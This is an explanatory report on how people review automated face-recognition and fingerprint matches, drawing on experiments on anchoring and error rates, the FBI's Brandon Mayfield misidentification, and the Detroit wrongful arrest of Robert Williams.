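In the other case, one candidate had supposedly committed similar crimes before, one had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and one had served in the Coast Guard. Of the participants who picked someone, 51 percent picked the man with the record, 26 percent the man in prison and 23 percent the Coast Guard veteran. A criminal record can be relevant to an investigation, but a detective who lets it influence the face comparison may later count it twice, once as background and once as part of the match.

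Participants picked the man whose case details showed he was in prison at the time of the crime about as often as they picked the veteran. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that many participants noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates. That is likely, because only 14 percent passed the attention check. The experiment also used white faces for the scores and Black faces for the case details, so it cannot show for certain that details influence people more than scores do.

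A larger test of similarity scores also found little effect on choices. Italy's police system always returns 50 faces, each with a similarity percentage. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) imitated this system with 180 untrained people in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*. Some participants saw no percentages, some saw them, and some saw them but were told to ignore them. Across all the lists, neither the percentages nor the instruction significantly affected accuracy.

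The layout affected how often people picked an innocent person when the right person was not on the list. People who saw many faces on one screen did so 28 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for people who saw the faces one or four at a time. Showing percentages may also have increased wrong picks when faces appeared one at a time. On lists without the right person, wrong picks rose from 24 percent without percentages to 44 percent with them, and to 52 percent when people had to ignore them. With only 20 people in each group, this pattern could be due to chance.

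Neither experiment rules out that scores influence reviewers. Both used untrained people, and the order of a candidate list has swayed fingerprint examiners. But for face searches, the evidence that a verdict of "same person" influences reviewers is stronger than the evidence that a score beside the face does.

### How people judge the errors of current algorithms

Most of these experiments used standard test faces or older software. Edakoth and colleagues instead collected false matches from four current commercial algorithms and asked 801 untrained adults to judge them. They did not show the volunteers the algorithm's answer, so the results measure how well people tell the faces apart without anchoring.

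The team started with 2,290 good passport-style photographs of 2,087 people and left out comparisons between twins. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that gave false match rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. They used these thresholds to divide the false matches into three bands and took the highest-scoring pairs from each. Every volunteer judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine showing different people and three showing the same person, with no time limit. Volunteers answered on a scale from "absolutely certain these are different people" to absolutely certain they were the same person. The team counted "not sure" as a rejection.

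| Band, by false match rate | False matches that reviewers accepted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 |

The middle acceptance rate is calculated from the published sensitivity and criterion. Even in the strictest band, untrained volunteers rejected about four out of five false matches, which is good evidence that review is worth having. But they recognized only 67 percent of the mated pairs, even though the software had scored every mated pair higher than any non-mated pair. The team had deliberately chosen mated pairs with scores near the bottom of the range for mated pairs, which made them harder than average.

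These rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier street example, where a system produced 90 right alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If reviewers performed as participants did in the strictest band, they would keep about 60 right alerts and 210 false ones. The share of right alerts would rise from 8 to 22 percent, but 30 wanted people whom the system had correctly flagged would not be stopped.

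### Why a stricter threshold leaves fewer but harder errors

At a loose threshold, the false matches include many pairs of faces that a person can easily tell apart. Raising the threshold removes the least similar pairs first, leaving the ones the software scores as most similar. These pairs tend to look alike to people too. Notre Dame's Lucy Family Institute reports in *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* that humans and AI usually judge the similarity of faces in the same way. Carragher and Hancock found that people and their algorithm tended to make mistakes on the same pairs.

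Tightening the threshold still reduces the number of false matches much faster than it makes the remaining ones harder to spot. In a million comparisons between different people, a threshold of 1 in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, of which 900 fall in the loosest band, 90 in the middle one, 9 in the strictest and 1 above it. At the measured rates, reviewers would accept about 77, 9 and 2 of those in the three bands, or 88 in all. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 produces only 10 false matches, of which reviewers would accept 2 or 3. The share of false matches that reviewers accept more than doubles, but the number of innocent people they wrongly accept as matches falls by more than 95 percent. An owner should therefore not loosen a threshold to make the reviewer's job easier.

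A larger gallery also makes review harder, because it contains closer look-alikes. Better software can have the same effect, because it no longer makes the mistakes a person would catch at a glance. Edakoth and colleagues cite earlier research in which newer algorithms made the reviewer's task more difficult. In their own experiment, the four algorithms were about equally accurate, but some made errors that were harder to spot. In the strictest band, the published figures imply that reviewers accepted about 17 percent of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24 percent from a third and 29 percent from the fourth.

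A buyer could use such a difference to choose between products, but this one is based on very few face pairs. Each algorithm contributed only three pairs to the strictest band, and some of those pairs came from more than one algorithm. The experiment had enough reviewers to show reliably that people found some pairs harder than others, but it is weaker evidence that every false match from a particular algorithm would be hard.

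Police searches also differ greatly from the conditions in the experiment. Its strictest band ended at a false match rate of 1 in a million, while NIST's threshold test with 12 million mugshots requires about 1 in 4 billion. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do even worse with the look-alikes that pass such a strict threshold. They also used only good photographs and single pairs, whereas a detective may have a blurred probe image and a long list of candidates.

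### When errors are rare

Three-quarters of the pairs in that experiment were non-mated, which may have encouraged the volunteers to answer "different". By contrast, staff at an automatic passport gate rarely encounter a false match during a long, dull shift, because nearly every traveler is the person in the passport and the software is nearly always right.

Fysh and Bindemann imitated this in a third experiment with 30 students. Only 15 of the 210 pairs were non-mated. For the first 70 pairs, the students learned after each answer whether they had been right. Wrong labels appeared only among the last 70 pairs. On the non-mated pairs in that group, the students were 39 percentage points less accurate when the label was wrong than when it was right. Earlier, the gap had been 8 points for students who tried to ignore the labels and 22 for those who checked them.

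Trust in the labels could explain this result even if rarity had no effect. The pairs marked "unresolved" help separate the two explanations, because students had no suggested answer to follow. Students correctly rejected 63 and 69 percent of the unresolved non-mated pairs in the first two experiments, but as few as 40 percent in the third. They had apparently come to expect any two faces to match. This evidence is limited because each student saw only one wrongly labeled non-mated pair and one unresolved non-mated pair in the last part of the test.

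White and colleagues cite laboratory work on identity checks in which people were worse at detecting mismatches when only 10 percent of the pairs were mismatched. In passport offices, true matches on the candidate list are rare instead, because by one estimate only 1 application in 400 is fraudulent. Low vigilance there would probably lead staff to miss frauds.

The effect on an innocent person thus depends on how often the reviewer's alerts are correct. If most are false, as in the street example, reviewers have reason to be skeptical and may dismiss the few correct ones too. If an owner raises the threshold until nine alerts in ten are correct, reviewers learn to expect a correct match. The remaining false alerts are then unexpected, and they are also unusually convincing because they passed the higher threshold.

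Planting test cases would keep reviewers alert and show the agency how often they are wrong. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into the lists that staff check at work. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people who cannot be guilty, such as someone who died before the crime. Police can often recognize a wrong choice from a lineup because it includes people they know to be innocent, whereas any face a reviewer picks from an ordinary candidate list becomes a suspect.

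### Trained examiners and combined judgments

The best evidence in favor of human review comes from specialists. The seven examiners in the passport experiment did better than the other groups mainly because they picked fewer wrong people. They made 25 percent fewer errors than the untrained group on lists without the applicant, but they overlooked the applicant as often as everyone else did. Picking fewer wrong people is the right kind of skill for avoiding wrongful arrests. It is unclear where the examiners got it. They may have had a natural talent, or they may have learned from working together and hearing when they were wrong.

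Some people are exceptionally good at recognizing faces without professional training. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven of these "super-recognizers" got 76 percent right on a candidate-list test based on passport work, compared with 69 percent for forensic examiners and 46 percent for students. On single pairs, the three groups scored 97, 90 and 82 percent. The differences between super-recognizers and examiners could be due to chance, but both groups clearly beat the students. An agency could therefore improve its reviews by testing job applicants, but the super-recognizers still got about a quarter of the candidate lists wrong, and the examiners nearly a third.

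A job title is a poor substitute for such a test. UNSW (2018), the Australian university where White works, described a comparison of several groups of people in which accuracy varied widely within every group. Across the study, individual scores ranged from about 50 percent, close to guessing, to 100 percent. Combining several examiners' opinions gave better and more consistent results than relying on one. Combining one examiner with the best algorithm gave the most accurate results.

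That finding came from a different procedure than the experiments in which people made the system worse, so the results may not conflict. The researchers collected the person's judgment and the algorithm's separately and combined them afterward. When only one was wrong about a pair, the combination could correct the error. A person who has already seen the algorithm's answer may repeat its error.

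Police can copy only part of this procedure. They can hide the scores until the reviewer has recorded a decision, and they can ask a second reviewer who does not know the first reviewer's decision, as Stewart and Kukucka recommend. But both reviewers see only faces that the software selected for their similarity to the probe, so their agreement does not independently confirm the match.

Many agencies also do not use specialists. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report finding that only 5 percent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in comparing faces. Untrained staff at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Training would probably make these users more accurate, but it might not protect them from anchoring or from misleading case details. In an experiment at a mock crime scene, such details influenced experienced investigators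 as much as they influenced students.

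## Brandon Mayfield and the testing of fingerprint examiners

In 2004, three FBI examiners and an outside expert all matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer who had no connection with the attack. They made this error even though fingerprint examiners compare prints for a living and should be harder to mislead than the untrained staff who review many face matches. Later tests found that examiners very rarely match two prints from different people. Even so, a large share of their identifications can be wrong when few of the pairs they compare come from the same person.

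### From a plastic bag in Madrid to a jail in Portland

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found two usable fingerprints on a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations, and sent images of the prints to the FBI through Interpol. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, which investigates misconduct and mistakes inside the department, reconstructed what followed in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

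Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked seven features on one of the prints and ran a computer search for it. The FBI's databases held the fingerprints of more than 47 million people. The search of prints from criminal arrests returned 20 candidates, and Mayfield had the fourth-highest score. His prints were in that set because police had arrested him as a teenager in 1985 over a car burglary, a charge that was later dismissed. Green decided that Mayfield's left index finger had made the print. He then stopped comparing the print with the other candidates, which was normal practice in the laboratory.

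John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years of experience, verified the match on March 19. Michael Wieners, the head of the unit, agreed with it. Two other examiners looked at it informally and noticed differences as well as similarities, but neither completed a comparison.

The FBI began watching Mayfield around the clock that afternoon and later secretly searched his home and office. Agents learned that he was Muslim, had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, and had contacts with suspected terrorists. They found nothing that linked him to the bombings. He had no record of recent foreign travel, and his passport had expired.

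This independent evidence suggested that Mayfield was not involved, but investigators looked for ways to reconcile it with the fingerprint. They considered whether he had traveled under a false name, or had touched the bag in the United States before somebody else took it to Spain. One agent remarked that if Mayfield was guilty, he was "one cool customer."

On April 13 the FBI learned that the Spanish police laboratory's comparison of the prints had been negative. Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish disagreed, the FBI laboratory told its counterterrorism colleagues that it was "absolutely confident" in the match. Wieners flew to Madrid on April 21 to explain the FBI's reasoning, and the Spanish agreed to re-examine the prints. Three Spanish teams found differences they could not reconcile. Spanish and American officials gave conflicting accounts of when the FBI learned of these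 differences.

In early May, reporters began asking about an American suspect. The FBI feared that Mayfield would flee or destroy evidence, and on May 6 it arrested him as a material witness, someone whose testimony matters to a criminal case and who might not answer a subpoena. At a hearing on May 17, Mayfield's lawyers cited press reports of Spanish doubts. The judge replied that the only information he had was that the Spanish had come to agree with the FBI.

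Two days later Kenneth Moses, an expert selected by Mayfield's lawyers and appointed by the court, testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the FBI learned that the Spanish police had matched it to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The court released Mayfield to home detention on May 20, after two weeks in jail, and the FBI withdrew its identification on May 24. The FBI had maintained the identification for two months without any other evidence against Mayfield, until another laboratory found a better match.

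### How a search of millions found a look-alike

Examiners compare the places where a ridge of skin ends or splits in two, which they call points. When other FBI examiners later matched the Madrid print to Daoud, the points they used included ten that Green had used to match it to Mayfield. These points lay in roughly the same places on both men's fingers, with the same number of ridges between them. In several places a ridge ended on one man's finger and split on the other's, but the Madrid print was too unclear to show whether the ridge ended or split.

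The Inspector General found no systematic study of how rare such a resemblance is. In published examples, prints from different people had shared as many as eight or nine points, some only after somebody cropped the pictures to hide the differences. Moses said he had never seen or read of two people's prints sharing even eight.

A large gallery makes rare resemblances likely. Suppose that only one finger in 100 million would resemble the Madrid print this closely by chance. The FBI's databases covered about 470 million fingers, so

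expected look-alikes = 470,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 4.7

If detectives had instead found a suspect through witnesses or phone records and compared the print with that person's ten fingers, the chance of such a resemblance would have been one in 10 million. The same ten points would be far stronger evidence against that suspect than against someone the computer had picked from 47 million people because of the resemblance. The one-in-100-million figure is invented, but the comparison holds for any rare resemblance.

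Ken Smith, a member of the panel of outside experts that reviewed the case for the FBI, had spent 14 years on the board that investigates complaints about certified examiners. He had come across 25 to 30 wrong identifications, and all but one involved a candidate from a computer search. His experience is consistent with the arithmetic, but nobody can turn it into an error rate without knowing how many correct identifications also came from searches.

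The computer's ranking can also influence examiners. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012). They inserted 3,680 candidate lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied the position of the matching print, which affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. False identifications were more common near the top of the list, even when the matching print appeared further down.

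Rank is a weaker explanation in Mayfield's case, since three candidates scored higher than he did. The Inspector General also rejected the idea that Green trusted the computer too much. Green had run searches on at least seven other prints from the Madrid investigation without identifying anyone. The search led to the error by giving him an exceptionally similar print from the wrong person.

### How the examiners reread the print to fit Mayfield

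Green marked seven points in the Madrid print before the search, when he had not yet seen Mayfield's print. After comparing the two prints, he changed five of the points. He reinterpreted three splits as endings and one ending as a split, and moved another ending by one ridge. Each change brought his marking of the Madrid print closer to Mayfield's print. Daoud's finger later showed that four of the five original markings had been correct.

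Green also found new points. He eventually charted 15 similarities, but five of them matched nothing on Daoud's finger. The Inspector General concluded that Green had read blurred or ambiguous marks as points because Mayfield's print had points there, and called this "circular reasoning." Anchoring usually affects how someone weighs evidence, but here the proposed match changed what Green saw in the print, and those features then seemed to confirm the match.

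The examiners also relied on even smaller details, such as pores and tiny dots between ridges. Wieners found one pair of dots very persuasive. The pair appeared on a print Mayfield had given in the army, but not on another impression of the same finger taken the same day or on the one from his 1985 arrest. None of the tiny details the FBI cited had a counterpart on Daoud's finger.

The differences should have stopped the identification. Under the laboratory's rules, a single difference ruled out a match unless the examiner had a valid explanation for it. The whole upper left part of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's finger. Green attributed this part to a separate touch, perhaps by another person. But the ridges continued smoothly across the gap between the two parts, and the pressure was equal on both sides, which suggested a single touch.

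The examiners had explanations for the other differences as well, each plausible by itself, and the FBI described the match to the court as a "100% identification." But a match that needs several explanations is only as likely as all of them being right. If an identification depends on five independent explanations, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 59 percent.

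No rule required Green to write down what he saw in the Madrid print before he looked at a candidate. The changes were discovered only because the computer had stored his original seven points. The Inspector General recommended that examiners document the features of a crime-scene print before looking at a candidate. They could still change their minds, but they would have to notice and explain the change.

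### Verifiers who knew the first answer

FBI procedure required a second examiner to verify every identification. Massey knew when he began that Green had already declared a match. He declined to be interviewed and had left no notes of his reasoning, so the Inspector General could not establish whether Green's conclusion influenced him. Colleagues described him as someone who would not go along with another examiner's conclusion, and he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding. Wieners, however, admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his own review.

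The laboratory's record is another reason for doubt. Any disagreement between an examiner and a verifier had to go to a supervisor, but Wieners had not handled one since taking charge of his unit in 2001, though the unit had made thousands of identifications in that time. First examiners may have been unusually careful because they knew that somebody would check their work, or the verifiers may have caught very few mistakes.

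Research on how consistently examiners judge the same prints supports the second explanation. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 examiners on pairs they had judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1 percent of their identifications, and most of their changed decisions became inconclusive. The test pairs were probably harder than average casework. Still, the examiners failed to repeat about one in nine of their own identifications, so if a unit's verifiers never disagree in thousands of cases, they are probably not judging every case independently.

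The Inspector General was more cautious and did not find compelling evidence that the verification procedure had biased Massey, largely because Moses, who did not work for the FBI and had no colleague there to please, had reached the same conclusion as Massey. But Moses also knew what the FBI had decided. In a later talk about his error, he described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification." His agreement therefore cannot show whether the resemblance between the prints alone would have misled him.

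Knowing that others had declared a match did not make the error inevitable. The Spanish laboratory had heard the FBI's full case and still rejected the match. One difference was that its examiners took seriously the mismatch in the upper left of the print, which the FBI's examiners had explained away.

By mid-April, what the FBI had learned about Mayfield was probably also affecting the laboratory. The examiners had not known his religion when they made the match, but by the time the Spanish objected, they knew both that and his work for a convicted terrorist. Wieners conceded that the laboratory might have been more skeptical about the match if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman," a harmless character from American washing machine commercials. The match had led the FBI to investigate Mayfield, and the investigation's findings then made the match harder to question. The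 Inspector General considered this a likely contributing cause, though less important than the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's confidence in its own examiners.

Blind verification is a partial remedy. The second examiner receives the two prints without learning what the first examiner concluded. A laboratory must also send exclusions and inconclusive results for verification, because an examiner who sees only identifications can guess the first examiner's conclusion. The outside panel recommended blind checks in selected cases, and the Inspector General urged the FBI to adopt them.

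Even a blind verifier looks at the same two prints, so a close enough resemblance can mislead both examiners. When the FBI obtained Daoud's prints, its examiners disagreed at first. Two suggested that Mayfield had made the lower part of the latent print and Daoud the upper part. The laboratory first declared the print unfit for identification and did not formally attribute it to Daoud until July.

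### What tests of examiners found

The Mayfield case prompted the FBI to measure how often examiners make mistakes. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) reported the first large test in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*. They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 520 mated and 224 non-mated pairs. They chose the non-mated pairs from difficult comparisons that searches of the FBI's database had produced.

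The examiners first decided whether the crime-scene print was clear enough to use. If it was, they compared it with the known print and answered that the two came from the same source, that they came from different sources, or that the comparison was inconclusive. When the prints came from different sources and the crime-scene print was clear enough for an identification, the examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons, or about 0.1 percent. They made the opposite error much more often, wrongly excluding 7.5 percent of pairs from the same source, and 85 percent of the examiners did so at least once.

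Five examiners made the six false identifications, and no two made the same error. In five of the six cases, a large majority of the other examiners correctly excluded the pair. Ulery and colleagues concluded that routine blind verification would probably have caught all six.

The FBI has since replaced its search system with one that can find closer look-alikes. To see whether examiners were making more mistakes as a result, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, tested 156 examiners on pairs from the new system. Each examiner was assigned 20 mated and 80 non-mated pairs. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, report that the examiners gave 14,224 responses, 2,830 on mated pairs and 11,394 on non-mated pairs.

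| Examiner's answer | Mated pairs | Non-mated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Different sources | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print not clear enough to use | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The team found no evidence that false identifications had become more common. It suggested that the precautions some agencies have adopted for searching the larger database may be working. As in 2011, no two examiners made the same false identification, although other examiners repeated 15 percent of the wrong exclusions.

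These results are good evidence that trained examiners seldom make false identifications on their own, and that a blind second opinion would stop most of those they do make. But in the tests, one person misjudged a pair that others judged correctly, whereas in the Mayfield case four experienced examiners misjudged the same pair. The 2025 test contained only 151 non-mated pairs. If a resemblance as close as Mayfield's turns up once in 10,000 such pairs, a test of that size will almost certainly not include one.

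Examiners also differ in how much similarity they require. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attributed the variation among examiners to implicit personal thresholds for reaching a conclusion. One examiner can therefore identify a print that another calls inconclusive, even if both see the same features.

Results for fingerprints may not apply to other kinds of prints. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* describes a similar test with palm prints, in which the false positive rate was 0.7 percent and the false negative rate was 9.5 percent.

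### How often an identification is wrong

The 0.2 percent in the 2025 test is the share of non-mated pairs that examiners wrongly identified. But a detective or a jury needs to know what share of identifications are wrong. As with face searches, that share depends on the base rate, which here is the share of comparisons that are mated.

In the test, about 20 percent of the pairs were mated. At that rate, 10,000 comparisons would include 2,000 mated pairs, which would produce 1,252 correct identifications. The other 8,000 pairs would produce 16 false ones, so about 1.3 percent of all identifications would be wrong. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

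| Comparisons that are mated | Right identifications in 10,000 comparisons | False identifications | Share of identifications that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,130 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 20% | 1,252 | 16 | 1.3% |
| 5% | 313 | 19 | 5.7% |
| 1% | 63 | 20 | 24% |

The examiners are equally accurate in every row. False identifications double from the top row to the bottom, while correct identifications fall by 98 percent because there are far fewer true matches to find.

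A candidate list can bring the base rate close to the bottom of the table. Suppose a search returns 20 candidates and the culprit is among them half the time. If the examiner compares the print with every candidate, only 1 comparison in 40 is mated, and about 11 percent of identifications would be wrong. That figure is probably too high, because many of the 20 candidates would be easier to rule out than the pairs in the test.

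The figure of 24 percent is also uncertain. The published rate of 0.2 percent is rounded, and the unrounded rate could give anything from about 19 to 28 percent. One participant made most of the false identifications. Without that person, the rate would be about 0.1 percent or less, and no more than about 14 percent of identifications would be wrong at a base rate of 1 percent. Leaving the person out would be reasonable only if no working examiner were equally prone to error. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues concluded from this that error rates can depend heavily on who takes part.

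These figures all describe a single examiner's decision. The bottom row has 63 right identifications and 20 false ones. If a blind verifier confirmed three-quarters of the right ones and 1 in 20 of the false ones, about 47 right and 1 false would remain, so about 2 percent would be wrong. If the verifier always agreed with the first examiner, 24 percent would still be wrong. Blind verification would help less if the false identifications involved look-alikes as close as Mayfield's print, because the verifier would confirm more of them.

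Even specialists can easily confuse the two kinds of error rate. In the 2011 study, examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1 percent of comparisons of non-mated pairs. *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022), an article from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, instead explains the result as meaning that examiners were wrong once in every 1,000 times they declared a match. The actual figure was about 2 in 1,000, in a test where 68 percent of the decisions concerned mated pairs. If a smaller proportion had concerned mated pairs, a larger share of the declared matches would have been wrong.

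The mistake matters because courts use these studies to decide whether to admit fingerprint evidence. Soon after the 2011 results appeared, a federal judge relied on them when refusing to exclude a fingerprint match from the trial of a man accused of bombing a San Diego courthouse. The judge described the rate correctly, as six false positives among 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints. But a juror who hears "0.1 percent" without that explanation may think it is the chance that the match in the case is wrong.

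### The dispute over inconclusive answers

Researchers disagree about how to count inconclusive answers, which are not obviously right or wrong. The sharpest dispute is over a test in which handwriting examiners wrongly attributed two samples to the same writer in 114 of 3,713 decisions, or 3.1 percent. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objects that the 3,713 decisions include inconclusive answers, which treats them as correct. Without them, the rate is 114 in 3,166, or 3.6 percent. He also objects that the researchers left out wrong answers that examiners gave only as "probable."

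Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answer that inconclusive decisions count neither as errors in the false positive rate nor as correct in the true negative rate. They had published the rate that Kukucka prefers, along with several others. On "probable" answers, they say that examiners deliberately use different levels of certainty in both casework and tests.

For fingerprints, the choice of denominator makes little difference to the rate of false identifications. Leaving out every inconclusive answer and every unusable print in the 2025 test raises the rate on non-mated pairs from 0.2 to about 0.3 percent. The share of identifications that are wrong stays the same, since an inconclusive answer identifies nobody. Counting every inconclusive answer on a non-mated pair as an error would push the error rate above 13 percent, but most of those errors would not have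 put anyone under suspicion.

In the 2011 test, examiners could call a comparison inconclusive but add that the prints had corresponding features. Police could treat such an answer as a lead. Only 80.6 percent of these answers concerned mated pairs, compared with 99.8 percent of identifications. About one in five such leads would therefore have pointed to the wrong person, and the share would be higher if fewer pairs in the test were mated. Kukucka's objection about weaker conclusions applies wherever police act on them.

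Inconclusive answers could also distort test results if examiners give them more readily in tests than at work. In 2004 the FBI laboratory rarely used "inconclusive" when both prints were clear enough to compare. An examiner who could neither match nor exclude a suspect usually declared the crime-scene print of no value. The Inspector General worried that in a terrorism case this practice could push an examiner toward a match, for fear of letting the culprit go. A test that makes it easy to express doubt may therefore show fewer false identifications than the same examiners would make in such a laboratory.

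### Volunteers who know they are taking a test

Most of the 169 examiners in the 2011 test were volunteers, though some took part because their employers encouraged or required them to. They had a median of ten years' experience, and 83 percent were certified. If weaker examiners tend not to volunteer, the test overstates the profession's accuracy. Ulery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not draw a representative sample, because nobody has a list of all the examiners in the United States. They also warn that an average across such varied people and agencies has limited value.

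Supporters of the test reply that it was harder than ordinary work in other ways. The National Institute of Justice points out that the researchers deliberately included difficult comparisons and left out verification, and argues that real casework should therefore have error rates no higher than those measured. That is plausible for the average case, but less convincing for an unusually close look-alike from a search of millions of prints, or for an examiner like the one who made most of the false identifications in the 2025 study.

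The participants also knew they were taking a test. The researchers asked them to be as diligent as in their normal work and promised them anonymity, but nobody's liberty depended on their answers and no detective was waiting for a result. Examiners may be more careful when they know someone is measuring them, or less careful when mistakes have no consequences, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

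Ulery and colleagues agree that participants would ideally not know they were being tested. They judged a hidden test impractical across many agencies, because much casework involves physical objects whose handling police must document, and because procedures differ between agencies. But they thought it might be possible where the work is fully electronic. Dror's team had done something similar by placing its candidate lists in examiners' ordinary work. An agency could also plant its own test cases.

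Even with a better sample of examiners, it would be unclear what the tests measure. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, accept that examiners can be very accurate under the conditions tested, but they count only three large studies and note that examiners have no standardized method. One examiner may record the features of a crime-scene print before looking at a suspect's, while another, like Green, revises them afterward. An error rate averaged over both procedures does not show how often each one leads to a false identification, so a laboratory cannot use it to choose between them.

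## Detroit and the photo lineup as a check on a face match

Fingerprint examiners check a match by looking at the same two prints again, but police who get a name from a face search often show a witness a photo lineup instead. In the United States, a lineup usually has one picture of the suspect and five "fillers", pictures of people the police know to be innocent. If the witness picks the suspect, the choice looks like separate evidence. In Detroit, witnesses picked Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff from such lineups, and police arrested both for crimes they had not committed.

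### A search for a man in a baseball cap

On October 2, 2018, a man stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola store in Detroit. He stayed for two minutes and wore a St. Louis Cardinals cap, and the cameras filmed him from above. A salesperson had spoken with him face to face for about 25 seconds in good light, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed for Williams in his suit against the city. The suit settled, so no trial tested the complaint's account.

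Detroit police sent three stills from the video to the Michigan State Police on March 8, 2019, five months after the theft. The most detailed account of the search is *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023), which Williams's lawyers commissioned from King, an engineer who studies face recognition. Jennifer Coulson, the state police examiner, chose one still and cropped it to show only the thief. King estimates that the centers of the thief's eyes were 17 to 20 pixels apart. Software companies had told him that they could handle about 35 pixels if the picture was otherwise nearly ideal. In this still, the cap hid the forehead and hairline, and shadow covered much of the rest of the face.

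Coulson ran the Michigan search described earlier, in which two algorithms each returned 243 candidates from about 49 million images. The newer algorithm ranked an expired driver's license photo of Williams ninth, and the older one did not list him. Coulson also sent the search image to the FBI's system, which returns either 50 candidates or none, and it returned none.

Some of these results were stronger warnings than others. King thinks the older algorithm could not have handled such a poor picture accurately, so Williams's absence from its list means little. The picture may have been unusable for the FBI system. But the gallery also held Williams's current license photo, and neither algorithm listed it. Both license photos were of much better quality than the still, so if Williams had been the thief, the newer one should have scored well too. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups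 Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that when the top-ranked person's other photos do not also rank near the top, the person in the probe may not be in the gallery.

Coulson described how she works in the *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023). She compares facial features one candidate at a time. She usually looks at the top 25 candidates when the probe is clear and may look at as many as 150 when it is poor. She writes a report only when a comparison produces a lead, so there is no written record of how closely the other candidates resembled the thief or why she rejected them.

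In her report on Williams, she rated the still "poor". Of the 13 features on the form, she could compare only the eyes, nose, mouth, cheeks and facial hair without noting an obstruction. She sent the still and Williams's photo, but not the rest of the list, to a supervisor, who approved the lead four minutes later. The supervisor could judge whether the two faces looked alike, but not whether another candidate looked more like the thief.

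The state police warned in capital letters on their report that it was only an investigative lead and did not provide probable cause, the level of evidence that American police need for an arrest. Detroit's crime intelligence unit forwarded the report to the detective without making its own comparison.

### The lineup witness who had seen only the video

Donald Bussa, the detective who took over the case in May 2019, first tried to show a lineup to people who had been in the store, but Shinola did not want its employees to have to appear in court. Bussa then turned to Katherine Johnston, who worked for the store's security contractor. She had not been there during the theft and had only watched the video.

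At the lineup on July 30, Johnston held a still from the video and compared it with the six photos. A detective had already told her that face recognition had produced a suspect. Another detective presented the photos, but Bussa, who knew which one showed Williams, stayed in the room. After seven minutes, Johnston picked Williams.

The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) defines an eyewitness identification as testimony from memory by someone who saw the event. By that definition, no eyewitness identified Williams. Johnston did the same task as Coulson, with the same video and less training. As King points out, Detroit's rules barred detectives from treating the trained examiner's comparison as an identification, so they had no reason to trust Johnston's comparison more.

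What the detective had told Johnston may also have made her more willing to pick somebody. *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (Kovera, 2023), a psychologist's analysis for Williams's lawyers, describes an experiment in which students saw a staged act of vandalism and then a lineup without the vandal. When the instructions implied that he was there, 78 percent picked somebody, compared with 33 percent when the instructions said he might not be. A detective did tell Johnston that the culprit might not be in the lineup, but Kovera cites other research in which an earlier hint weakened the effect of that instruction.

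Having a picture of the culprit does not necessarily prevent mistakes either. In another experiment that Kovera describes, people looked at a live person for 30 seconds and then tried to find that person among ten photos. When the person was not among them, 20.5 percent of participants picked somebody anyway. The figure was 37.8 percent when the live person stayed in front of participants while they looked at the photos.

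Kovera also counts the seven minutes against Johnston's choice, because accurate witnesses usually recognize a face within seconds. That argument is weaker here because the research on speed concerns people choosing from memory, and carefully comparing one still with six photos could reasonably take several minutes.

Accounts differ on which photo of Williams the police put in the lineup. It was his current license photo according to the complaint, but an outdated one according to Argueta and colleagues. If the complaint is right, Johnston picked a photo that neither algorithm had included among its 243 candidates. That would make what she had heard about the face match a more likely explanation for her choice, although a photo left off such a list can still resemble the thief more than any filler does.

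Bussa's request for an arrest warrant stated that "Facial recognition came back with a hit". According to the complaint, the request also reported that Johnston had picked Williams, but omitted that she had never seen the thief in person. A magistrate reading it would have seen two pieces of evidence, but Johnston had only repeated the comparison the software made.

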